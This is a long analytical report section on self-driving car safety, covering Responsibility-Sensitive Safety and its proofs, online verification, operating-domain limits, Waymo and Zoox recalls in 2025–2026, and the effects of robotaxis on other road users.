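RSS assumes that a pedestrian standing in a residential street may set off in any direction. With the paper's example values, the pedestrian speeds up at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows down at the same rate, travelling 50 centimetres in total. The car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them.

Under RSS, a car on a road where cars have priority may assume that a person on the pavement will stay there. If the person steps out while there is still room to stop, the car must brake. If there isn't enough room, the car could hit them at normal speed and bear no responsibility under the rules. Many drivers would accept this rule beside a fast road but not outside a school.

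Hidden people are harder to account for, because a car that had to allow for someone behind every parked van moving at any speed couldn't drive down the street. RSS therefore assumes a maximum speed at which a hidden person might emerge, and this maximum can vary from place to place.

Whether a speed counts as careful depends on how fast we assume a hidden child can move. Suppose a child is hidden 1.5 metres to the side of the path of a car travelling at 17 miles per hour. With the brakes and response time from the van example at the start of the report, the car needs 1.4 seconds to stop. If the child moves at no more than 1 metre per second, they take at least 1.5 seconds to reach the path, and the car has already stopped. A child running at 3 metres per second gets there in half a second, when the car is still doing about 14 miles per hour.

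### Independent checks

The original proofs were written by hand, some only as sketches. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) restated the basic rules precisely enough for a computer and found some inconsistencies. They then looked at nine tools for automatically verifying systems that combine software and physics. None could express the problem, so they published it as a challenge.

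Strauss and Mitsch (2023) later proved part of it in *Slow Down, Move Over*, using KeYmaera X, a program for building and checking proofs about such systems. They covered two cars in one lane, driving in the same direction or towards each other. The central condition in the same-direction proof is that if both cars started braking now, the rear one at b_min and the front one at b_max, the rear car would stop behind the front one. They showed that this condition stays true during both free driving at a safe distance and the proper response.

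They also proved that the safe gap is the smallest possible. If the cars start even slightly closer, some behaviour that the assumptions allow leads to a crash. A developer who wants denser traffic therefore has to change the assumptions, because no formula can guarantee safety with a smaller gap in the same situation.

The proof leaves out sideways movement, which Strauss and Mitsch say doesn't follow easily from the lengthwise case, and tyre friction, which would need much harder mathematics. To find out when the proof applies, they generate a monitor from it that compares a car's behaviour with the model. They tested the monitor in a simulation where the rear car's faulty controller kept accelerating when it should have braked. It raised the alarm early enough that braking would have prevented the crash.

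### Criticisms and replies

Koopman and colleagues found a case that the original distance formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but if the rear car has better brakes, they can collide before stopping. In the worked example, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s². The front car stops so far down the road that the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car closes in by 0.75 metres during its response time and by another 1.1 metres before its harder braking makes it the slower car, so the cars would collide if the gap were less than 1.9 metres.

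Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for this case. The original RSS proof and the one by Strauss and Mitsch are both correct because they assume that b_min is smaller than b_max. A developer who used the original formula without that condition would be making a mistake. Intel, which owned RSS, funded the work by Koopman and colleagues and employed one of them.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into small sets, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving a safe gap for the worst case in each. The car would also become more cautious when, say, a ball rolls into the street and a child may follow. Using separate gaps avoids driving everywhere as if on ice, but the guarantee then depends on the car recognising which conditions it is in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had also said that the braking values could change for wet roads, ice and snow.

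Another complaint, raised by Cai and colleagues, is that RSS doesn't guarantee that a car will make progress. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules to avoid needless waiting. For example, a car joining a main road may pull out in front of traffic that has priority, as long as that traffic can stop in time. This should help in practice, but it doesn't prove that the car will ever find a gap.

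*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises the more basic objection that RSS is written as equations of motion, so nobody could use logic to work out what its rules imply together. The paper restates the rules as obligations and permissions, such as that a car must not drive aggressively but may drive assertively. It treats the line between the two as dependent on what a particular society accepts. That seems right, and it means that a proof of compliance in one country may show little about acceptable driving in another.

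### Checking a plan against all lawful behaviour

Traffic law offers another way to limit which actions by other road users a car must consider. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes work by Althoff and others that calculates everywhere another road user could go, but leaves out any behaviour that would make that person solely responsible for a crash. In Pek and colleagues' approach (2020), the car makes this kind of calculation while driving and checks each plan against everything other road users could lawfully do.

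Online verification checks the situation the car is actually in. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), engineers who verify a car before it goes on the road can examine only certain classes of situation. Online verification estimates everywhere the car and other road users could be over the next few moments, and a plan is safe if the car could never be in the same place as anyone else at the same time. According to the 2018 paper, such guarantees, including that of RSS, extend one or two seconds ahead, so the car has to keep repeating the check.

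Assuming that other drivers obey traffic law makes their reachable sets much smaller. If an oncoming driver keeps to their own side of the road, the car can pass them, as human drivers do.

But the guarantee doesn't cover people who break the law. Suppose the car wants to turn across a road, and a bend 60 metres away could hide oncoming traffic. The turn takes 3.5 seconds. At the speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, a hidden car would take 4.3 seconds to arrive, so the turn passes the check. At 80 kilometres per hour, it would arrive in 2.7 seconds, before the turn is finished. An engineer could allow for speeding, but would then have to decide how much, just as with b_max.

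Mehdipour and colleagues report that researchers have tested this standard, which they call "legal safety", in critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. These recordings are a stronger test than invented scenes because real drivers and pedestrians do things that designers may not think of. However, the recorded people can't react to the car being tested.

Online verification and RSS differ mainly in how they describe other road users. RSS reduces each encounter to a few numbers, which makes it quick to calculate and easy to inspect. Online verification can use the shape of the road and the details of the law, but someone must first translate the law into precise rules, which can leave gaps. The two also overlap. Mehdipour and colleagues describe work that combines RSS with predictions of where other road users could be, and work that writes RSS's assumptions in temporal logic so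 that existing tools can test whether a car complies.

### Correcting plans that would break the law

Online verification uses traffic law to predict what other people will do, while runtime enforcement applies it to the car's own plan. REDriver, a runtime enforcement system that Sun and colleagues tested on the Apollo driving program, checks whether the plan satisfies each traffic-law formula and also gives it a score. If the car's speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second and the plan has it moving at 3.89, the score is 0.5 − 3.89, or −3.39. A negative score means a violation, and a small positive one is a warning. When a rule has two conditions, its score is the lower of their scores if they are joined by "and", or the higher if they are joined by "or".

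REDriver uses these scores to find the change that would help most, such as a lower speed or a stop further back. Earlier enforcement systems mostly applied the emergency brakes. REDriver checks the car's plan and then its control commands, because some duties, such as turning on the fog lights, don't appear in the plan.

REDriver can treat the planner as a black box, so it should also suit planners that nobody can verify. But Sun and colleagues don't prove that it will always find a lawful plan. Its scores also depend on predictions of where other road users will go, and those can be wrong even if the sensor data are accurate, which Sun and colleagues assume.

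### Who sets the assumptions?

All of these methods need someone to decide what counts as reasonable behaviour by other road users. The industry's main attempt to agree on this is IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022. For a range of common driving situations, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake or how quickly a driver might respond, but it doesn't prescribe the numbers. Two developers can therefore both follow the standard while one assumes cars ahead brake at up to 8 m/s² and the other assumes up to 10, which changes the gap in the worked example from 16 metres to 24.

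This makes the assumptions easier to compare, but it doesn't fix their values, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had asked regulators to do. One reason to leave the values open is that the right limits depend on the road, the weather and the vehicles in each country. But without the values, a city can learn very little from a claim of compliance about how closely the cars will follow a cyclist or how fast they will pass a row of parked vans.

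Mobileye is the clearest example of a company using such rules. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that RSS was running in Mobileye's test fleet of fully automated vehicles, and Strauss and Mitsch described it in 2023 as the basis of the company's self-driving car.

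## What happens when a car is confined to conditions it can handle?

A rule about following distance or hidden pedestrians protects people only while its assumptions are true. Developers can't make them true everywhere, but they can choose where and when their cars drive. A company might open service in a city without snow, keep its cars off freeways and suspend rides when a storm is coming. Conditions can still change during a trip, so the car also has to detect when it has left its operational design domain (ODD), stop somewhere safe and get help.

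### Maps, weather and speed

Confining cars to a mapped area makes perception easier. The company records the lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights in advance, so the car doesn't have to infer from camera images which lane leads where. Engineers can also exclude from the area any junction that the car handles badly. But the map shows the road as it was when surveyed. If a road crew later diverts traffic with cones, the car has to detect from the cones that its map is out of date.

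Limiting the weather a car can drive in removes some of the disturbances that blind sensors or make tyres slip. A company can apply these limits to a whole city by watching the forecast, but the forecast won't show that a blocked drain has flooded an underpass.

A car restricted to low speeds can recognise an obstacle much later and still stop in time. With the brakes and response time from the van example, it needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour, compared with 69 metres from 65. However, a car that avoids the freeway passes more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians on the same trip.

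### Noticing that conditions have changed

A car can easily check its position on the map, the time of day and its own speed. Recognising a closed lane, deep water or smoke is much harder, because it depends on the same imperfect perception that made the limits necessary. If the car doesn't detect the cones marking a closed lane, it does not register that it has left its ODD and continues at normal speed.

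Making a car's monitor more sensitive to unusual conditions also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose a car on a freeway meets a closed lane once every 5,000 miles. Its monitor recognises 99 per cent of them but also raises a false alarm once every 1,000 miles. Over 500,000 miles, the monitor catches 99 of 100 closed lanes and raises 500 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms are false. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would then miss more closed lanes. Needless braking also injures people. Engadget cites a TechCrunch investigation of workplace injuries among people who test driverless cars, which found that the most common cause was abrupt braking, often for debris that wasn't there.

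Companies can do part of the check outside the car, for example by giving it a list of planned roadworks. California's 2026 rules let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars must stay out of or leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These measures help only with hazards that somebody has noticed and reported in time.

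### Stopping safely

A driverless car that can't continue its trip tries to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. Ideally it pulls into a parking space or onto a shoulder. If a vital part has failed, it may have to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. Passengers can also request a stop. Engadget describes a "Pull Over" command in the Waymo and Tesla apps that tells the car to find a safe place.

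Stopping saves engineers from having to plan a response to every possible surprise, but it is not always safe. A driver approaching at 65 miles per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 6 metres per second each second needs about 114 metres to stop. If a robotaxi has stopped in its lane just beyond a bend, that driver may not have enough room. On a railway crossing, the car should keep moving. The car also has to find a stopping place using its own perception system, which may be the part that has failed. Sometimes the car stops without selecting a place. Engadget reports that contractors at Zoox told TechCrunch the company's software sometimes shut down and caused a sudden, dangerous stop.

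### Asking a person for help

With remote assistance, the car sends its camera views and a question to a remote operator, who answers the question or suggests a path. The car usually still steers and brakes itself. A person can make sense of a handwritten detour sign that no engineer planned for.

Remote assistance works only if the car detects that it needs help and has time to wait for an answer. A car at 65 miles per hour travels 290 metres if the person takes ten seconds to reply, so remote assistance mostly suits a car that has already stopped or slowed down. The person also sees the road through the car's cameras, so mud on a lens can cause both the person and the car to make mistakes.

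The people who assist these cars remotely also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary on the news aggregator Head Topics. The NTSB is investigating a school-bus incident in Austin on 12 January and similar ones there.

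Another difficulty is that many cars can need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask a question every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about four agents are busy at a time, so a team of ten copes easily. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 1,000 cars ask within a minute, the ten agents can answer only 20 questions a minute, so the last car waits 50 minutes and may block a street the whole time.

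### The recalls of 2025 and 2026

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and recall them. For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means sending new software to cars it already owns. The number of vehicles in a recall includes every car with the faulty software, even if it never did anything wrong. The recall for smoke is Zoox's, and the others in the table are Waymo's.

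| Problem | Recall filed | Vehicles | Incidents listed | Collisions or injuries | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on before a school bus was ready | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | No collisions | New software by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | None listed | Tighter operating limits at first, with a final fix to follow |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | None listed | New software by 29 June 2026 |
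| Smoke (Zoox) | July 2026 | Over 100 | 1 | Not given | Not given |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | None | No freeway driving until new software is ready |
| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 | One collision | New software by 6 November 2026 |

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after the media reported that a Waymo car had failed to stay stopped for one (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

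Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, most of the fleet received software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. As in Singapore's driving handbooks, two sensible rules conflicted, and the software gave priority to the wrong one.

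Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident on 22 September. The filing's count of 12 citations is incomplete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Atlanta's schools recorded six violations and Austin's school district documented 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing. The Austin district complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended", Government Technology reports. It also asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses were loading and unloading, according to The Robot Report.

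On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked, on 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

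NHTSA's comparison is weaker evidence against Waymo's fix than it sounds. Waymo traces the fault to software that was widely in use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year had passed since. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following year, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by three-quarters. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because NHTSA refers to "a large number" of incidents without publishing the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. NHTSA's query is also not a finding that the fix failed.

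Still, incidents continued after the fix, which Waymo had meant to stop this behaviour. The remote agent's mistake suggests one reason, which is that a car can pass a school bus for more than one cause. The new software stopped the cars from prioritising the bus's progress over staying still, but it didn't rule out other causes, such as bad advice from a person.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp-closure sign in Phoenix and into planned roadworks, according to the company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Five more did the same on 19 April, the filing says. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working.

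Waymo said some cars didn't recognise the construction zone and some gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A passenger in one incident that month told CBS News he could see construction signs, lights and distant police as the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and issued the June recall. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made remote assistance more available. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

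The problem came back in the autumn. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars failed to recognise lanes closed with cones, patrol cars or work vehicles, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's description of the November filing. On 6 November, Waymo tightened its operating limits to keep cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into roadworks marked with cones. Waymo added further limits on 10 and 11 November.

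On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways for both passenger service and driverless testing, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited three that had entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. CBS News reports that the DMV will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

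Waymo then suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto. The company continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and is still working on new software for the recall it filed on 19 November.

The three entries on 9 November are the clearest evidence about operating limits in this record. Waymo knew about the hazard and had changed its limits to avoid it, yet its cars reached closed lanes within three days. A ban on all freeway driving should work better, because a car's map can show which roads are freeways but not whether a crew closed a lane an hour ago.

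### Water, smoke and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. This happened in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

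Waymo narrowed its ODD the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. That was probably the quickest way to protect passengers, but it left the car's response to deep water unchanged. The restrictions also don't seem to have been enough. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

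Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency, Engadget reports. This is a more basic problem, because a car has to identify smoke before it can apply a rule about avoiding it.

The hand-signal recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026. A police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause.

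Wang and colleagues found that some driver-assistance systems can already remember a traffic sign after losing sight of it. An officer's signal is harder to handle because it can change while the officer is out of sight. If the car obeys the last signal for only ten seconds, a slow lorry can block its view of the officer for longer. But if it obeys that signal until it sees a new one, it may still be waiting at the junction after the officer has left. Waymo updated its cars between mid-September and 6 November, so the complete fix took six months.

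### Was perception to blame?

A car restricted to an ODD can fail because it doesn't notice that it has left the ODD, as in the Zoox smoke case and some of the closed-lane cases. It can also fail after detecting what matters. The Waymo cars had stopped or slowed for the school bus, detected the flood water and obeyed the officer's first signal, but their software ranked two rules wrongly, chose too weak a response or didn't keep an instruction in memory.

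Engineers can correct a ranking without building a better detector. However, besides an accurate warning that it has left its ODD, the car needs a safe response that it maintains until the danger has passed.

### How much does a repair cover?

Waymo presents recalls as evidence that its safety process works. In November 2026 it told Engadget that they were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had announced the school-bus recall a year earlier. According to The Robot Report, he said that the company was proud of its cars' safety record, but that high standards meant recognising when the cars should behave better.

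When a human driver learns from a mistake, other drivers mostly don't, but Waymo can correct thousands of cars within weeks. New faults also spread in the same way. The mid-September 2025 update brought the school-bus fault to most of the fleet at once, and on 18 May seven cars made much the same mistake.

A repair can also address only a few of a problem's causes. Suppose there are 20 equally common ways for a lane closure to confuse a car, such as widely spaced cones, a patrol car parked across the lane, or a sign hidden by a lorry. The 13 entries in the June recall happened on only three days. If the cars that failed on the same day did so for the same reason, engineers had seen at most three of the 20, and fixing those would leave at least 17. Some of the autumn incidents fit this pattern, since patrol cars or work vehicles marked some of the closures. The three cars on 9 November fit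 it less well, because they drove past cones into roadworks, much as the cars had in May.

The recurrence shows that the June repair was incomplete, but the repair may still have helped. The filings list 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. If Waymo's cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than half. Both periods include days when Waymo had restricted freeway driving.

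All these counts are small next to the roughly 50 million miles Waymo's cars drive each quarter. Raw totals can also mislead when a fleet is growing. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

The rate of a specific failure should be measured per encounter, though, because most miles contain no school bus or closed lane. If Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, they meet 10,000 a quarter. A hundred illegal passes in a quarter would be one per 500,000 miles, but one per 100 stopped buses.

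## How do these approximations affect other people on the road?

When a robotaxi can't determine how to proceed and stops, its passengers are usually safe, but a bus or an ambulance may be stuck behind it. The braking theorem in the van example covered only the child in front of the car, not anyone behind it, so a car could satisfy the theorem and still hold up traffic on a whole street.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines reward functions, the formulas that score a driving program's behaviour while it learns. Any outcome the formula leaves out has no effect on the score. If the formula counts collisions and the car's own journey time but not other people's time, the program loses no points for delaying others by blocking a junction. The paper lists many groups with a stake in the formula, including cyclists, nearby residents and the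 governments that maintain the roads. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a formula serves them all.

The study covered 19 research publications, not the software in commercial robotaxis. But it notes that designing a cost function for a conventional planner is the same problem, so a developer who doesn't use this kind of learning can make the same omission.

### Cars that block the street

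A short stop can cause a long queue. If a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and a robotaxi blocks it for ten minutes, 100 vehicles will be waiting. At 7.5 metres each, they stretch back 750 metres, probably through several other junctions. If the lane can then carry 1,200 vehicles an hour, the queue takes another ten minutes to clear. The total delay is about 17 vehicle-hours.

Human-driven cars also break down and block lanes, but usually one at a time. A self-driving fleet can stop all at once because its cars share software, a data connection and a control centre. Engadget reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. It also lists similar congestion in San Antonio, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Atlanta, and names power cuts as another cause.

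On 20 December 2025, such a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. However, some cars first sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that replies were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

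The cars' caution was reasonable at each junction. A company could hire more remote workers, but most of the new hires would be idle until the next power cut. It could also let the cars cross dark junctions without input from a remote worker, which would clear the street sooner but remove a check on the cars' decisions.

### Ambulances, fire engines and police

Emergency scenes are difficult for a car that relies on a map and a ranking of traffic rules. A fire engine may park across two lanes, with a hose over the third, while a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road. A human driver can mount the kerb to let an ambulance past, or reverse when a firefighter shouts. A driverless car that ranks "stay off the pavement" above "make way" will stay where it is. If it stops because it is unsure, it may block the ambulance's only way through.

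Engadget reports that robotaxis have interfered with first responders and driven into police standoffs. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says Waymo's cars have disrupted emergency services in San Francisco and Dallas. The entry is fairly weak evidence because its summary is AI-generated and doesn't count the disruptions. It is enough to show that robotaxis sometimes obstruct emergency crews, but not whether they do so more often than the human drivers they replace.

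Even a reliable count of delays would not show how much each one mattered. A two-minute wait behind a stopped car makes little difference to most ambulance calls, but it can be fatal for someone in cardiac arrest. An average delay per mile, like an average crash rate, could be very low even if it included the few cases that the fire service worries about.

### Braking for things that aren't there

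Stopping for an obstacle that turns out to be a plastic bag isn't necessarily a mistake. Let p be the probability that the object is solid, H the harm from hitting it if it is, and B the harm from braking hard if it isn't. On average, braking is better when

pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + H)

If hitting a solid object is 999 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever p is above 0.1 per cent. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 stops would be needless. If the developer leaves out B, the car should brake for any object with the slightest chance of being solid.

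The risk of braking hard depends partly on who is behind. Suppose a self-driving car detects an object that could be a bag or a child. The car and the driver following it are both travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour), 15 metres apart. The car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and hits the stopped car at about 27 miles per hour. If the car had braked at only 3 metres per second squared, the vehicles would have stayed at least about 8 metres apart. Gentle braking also gives the car more time to identify the object, but if it is a child, the car may not stop in time.

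According to Engadget, researchers at the University of California, Irvine found that self-driving cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects beside the road. This finding concerns how the cars respond to such objects and doesn't show how often a passenger will experience one of these stops. In a related case, NHTSA spent four years investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system for braking without cause.

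The best-documented injuries are to test drivers. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, based on federal workplace-safety data that TechCrunch obtained. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

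These counts are probably too low, since Engadget notes that employers have to report only some injuries. They also can't be used to estimate passengers' risk, because test cars often run unfinished software and the number of hours driven isn't given. But they show a harm that crash statistics can miss, because a person in a car can get whiplash without a collision.

### Do robotaxis get hit from behind more often?

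If needless braking were causing many crashes, other vehicles should rear-end robotaxis unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended at 0.60 times the rate for human-driven cars. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true rates could be equal, but there is no sign in the data that Waymo's is much higher.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, but being hit from behind makes up almost twice as large a share of its crashes as of human drivers' crashes. One possible explanation is that a careful car can avoid running into others but has less control over the driver behind, so crashes of this kind should fall least. Another is that the cars would be hit even less often if they braked less abruptly. Researchers can't separate these explanations using crash counts alone. They would need to know how hard each car was braking before the collision,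 and why.

A self-driving car can contribute to a crash even when another driver is at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and concluded that the company probably couldn't have prevented most of them. That fits the low injury rates. But a driver who runs into a car that braked for an obstacle that wasn't there is usually at fault in law, even though the crash wouldn't have happened without the false detection. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assigns blame in much the same way, so a car can obey all its rules and still endanger the people behind it. Fortune (2024) reported on a federal investigation of Zoox cars that braked suddenly and were hit from behind by motorcyclists.

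### Can driverless cars make traffic smoother?

Cautious driving doesn't always slow everyone down. When people drive in a dense line, a tap on the brakes can grow into a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards along the road. In a 2018 field experiment by Stern, Cui and colleagues, more than 20 vehicles drove around a circular track, and these waves formed without any obstacle. Controlling the speed of a single vehicle was enough to damp them. The track had no junctions or pedestrians, so the result applies best to a busy motorway.

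On city streets, the effect may depend on the goal the cars are given. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning routing games* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) simulates commuters choosing between a shorter route, where they must give way, and a slightly longer one that has priority. The simulated human drivers first adjusted their choices day by day until none of them could gain by switching. The researchers then added driverless cars, which learned their routes by trial and error.

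In the first version, each driverless car tried only to minimise its own travel time. In the others, its reward was

r = αe + βm

Here e falls as the car's own trip takes longer, m falls as the car delays others more, and α and β set how much each counts. To calculate m, the team removed the car from the simulation and measured how everyone else's travel time changed. The table shows average travel times at the end of training under three learning methods, when the same choices always produced the same traffic.

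| What each driverless car took into account | Driverless cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Its own travel time | 62 to 66 s | 64 to 70 s |
| Also its effect on other driverless cars | 57 to 58 s | 51 to 52 s |
| Also its effect on everyone | 58 to 59 s | 51 to 52 s |

Driverless cars that took others into account shortened everyone's trips, including their own. Human drivers gained most, even when the driverless cars considered only one another. Total travel time also fell in a larger simulation based on the road network of Saint-Arnoult.

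The table compares considerate driverless cars with selfish ones, not with a street that has no driverless cars. It also comes from a network that the team designed to study this problem. Calculating m takes a lot of computation, because ten cars choosing between two routes can make 1,024 combinations of choices, and each combination needs ten extra simulations. Finally, m limits the influence of extreme delays, which helps the cars learn, but a formula for real streets should probably not discount a very long delay to an ambulance.

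The paper cites some studies suggesting that driverless cars could reduce congestion and others suggesting that they could increase emissions. Another study found that cars acting together can benefit human drivers or systematically disadvantage them, depending on the cars' goals. Cars that choose routes selfishly may also need the equivalent of several years of commuting to settle on good ones, while everybody else drives among them.

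### Gaze, gestures and control of the street

A pedestrian at a crossing often looks at an approaching driver to check that he has seen her, and crosses when he nods. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) ask what happens when a driverless car ignores such signals. A car could track the eye movements of people at the kerb, or it could keep a standard distance from everyone. The second option is many orders of magnitude easier to train, so developers have a strong reason to choose it. The paper calls this "pruning information".

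At a four-way stop, a self-driving car might respond only to how far away the other vehicles are, and ignore pedestrians' gaze, drivers' hand gestures and horns. A few such cars would be a minor nuisance, because people could learn to treat them differently. But if one company's fleet of these cars came to dominate a city, much of the traffic wouldn't respond when people tried to communicate by looking and waving.

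Gilbert and colleagues argue that the company designing the cars would then have to choose. It could get the roads changed to suit what its cars can sense, which would amount to a private claim on public infrastructure. Or it could leave the roads as they are and give lower priority to the people its cars model poorly. They compare the first choice to monopoly, because a single supplier decides what counts as good driving for a whole city. They compare the second to monopsony, a market with only one buyer, because regulators, manufacturers and city departments would all end up working to support that company's sensors.

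The comparison with monopsony is a stretch, but the concern doesn't depend on it. Today, a city decides who has priority at a crossing, and residents can complain to it. If the company's software made that decision in practice, residents might not know anyone had made it. The paper therefore proposes "Reward Reports", public documents in which developers record what their system optimises, which signals they left out and why, and how its behaviour changes after release.

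A third option is to teach the car to recognise the missing signals. Waymo's cars already respond to police hand signals, and after the collision in May 2026, the company updated them to handle an officer who disappears from view. The work was slow and covered only one kind of gesture, but it shows that developers don't have to choose between rebuilding the street and ignoring people. Public authorities also still have considerable power over these companies. California, for example, barred Waymo from its freeways. The argument is most convincing for signals that are expensive to teach the car and used mainly by people who aren't customers.

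### Treating people as disturbances

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same four researchers and McKane Andrus, examines the habits of thought that lead to such omissions. It describes how engineers who study robots among people often add a human to their equations as an unmodelled disturbance. A car changing lanes, for example, might plan around what the other driver will probably do, and switch to a manoeuvre based on reachable sets if that driver does something unexpected. This is sensible for preventing a collision, but it treats the other driver as a disturbance like wind and ignores whether they mind being made to wait.

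Andrus and colleagues use a set of "abstraction traps" from earlier work on technology and society. Engineers fall into the framing trap when they draw the boundary of their system too tightly, as when a proof covers the car and the child in front but not the motorcyclist behind. They fall into the portability trap when they carry a solution into a place with different customs. Software that learned to merge in a city where drivers readily let others in may wait far too long in one where they don't.

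The formalism trap is mistaking a mathematical property for what people care about. Andrus and colleagues observe that people may judge a system's reliability more by whether they can predict its behavior than by whether it has been formally verified. A cyclist might prefer a car that always slows early to one that has a stronger formal guarantee but stops without warning.

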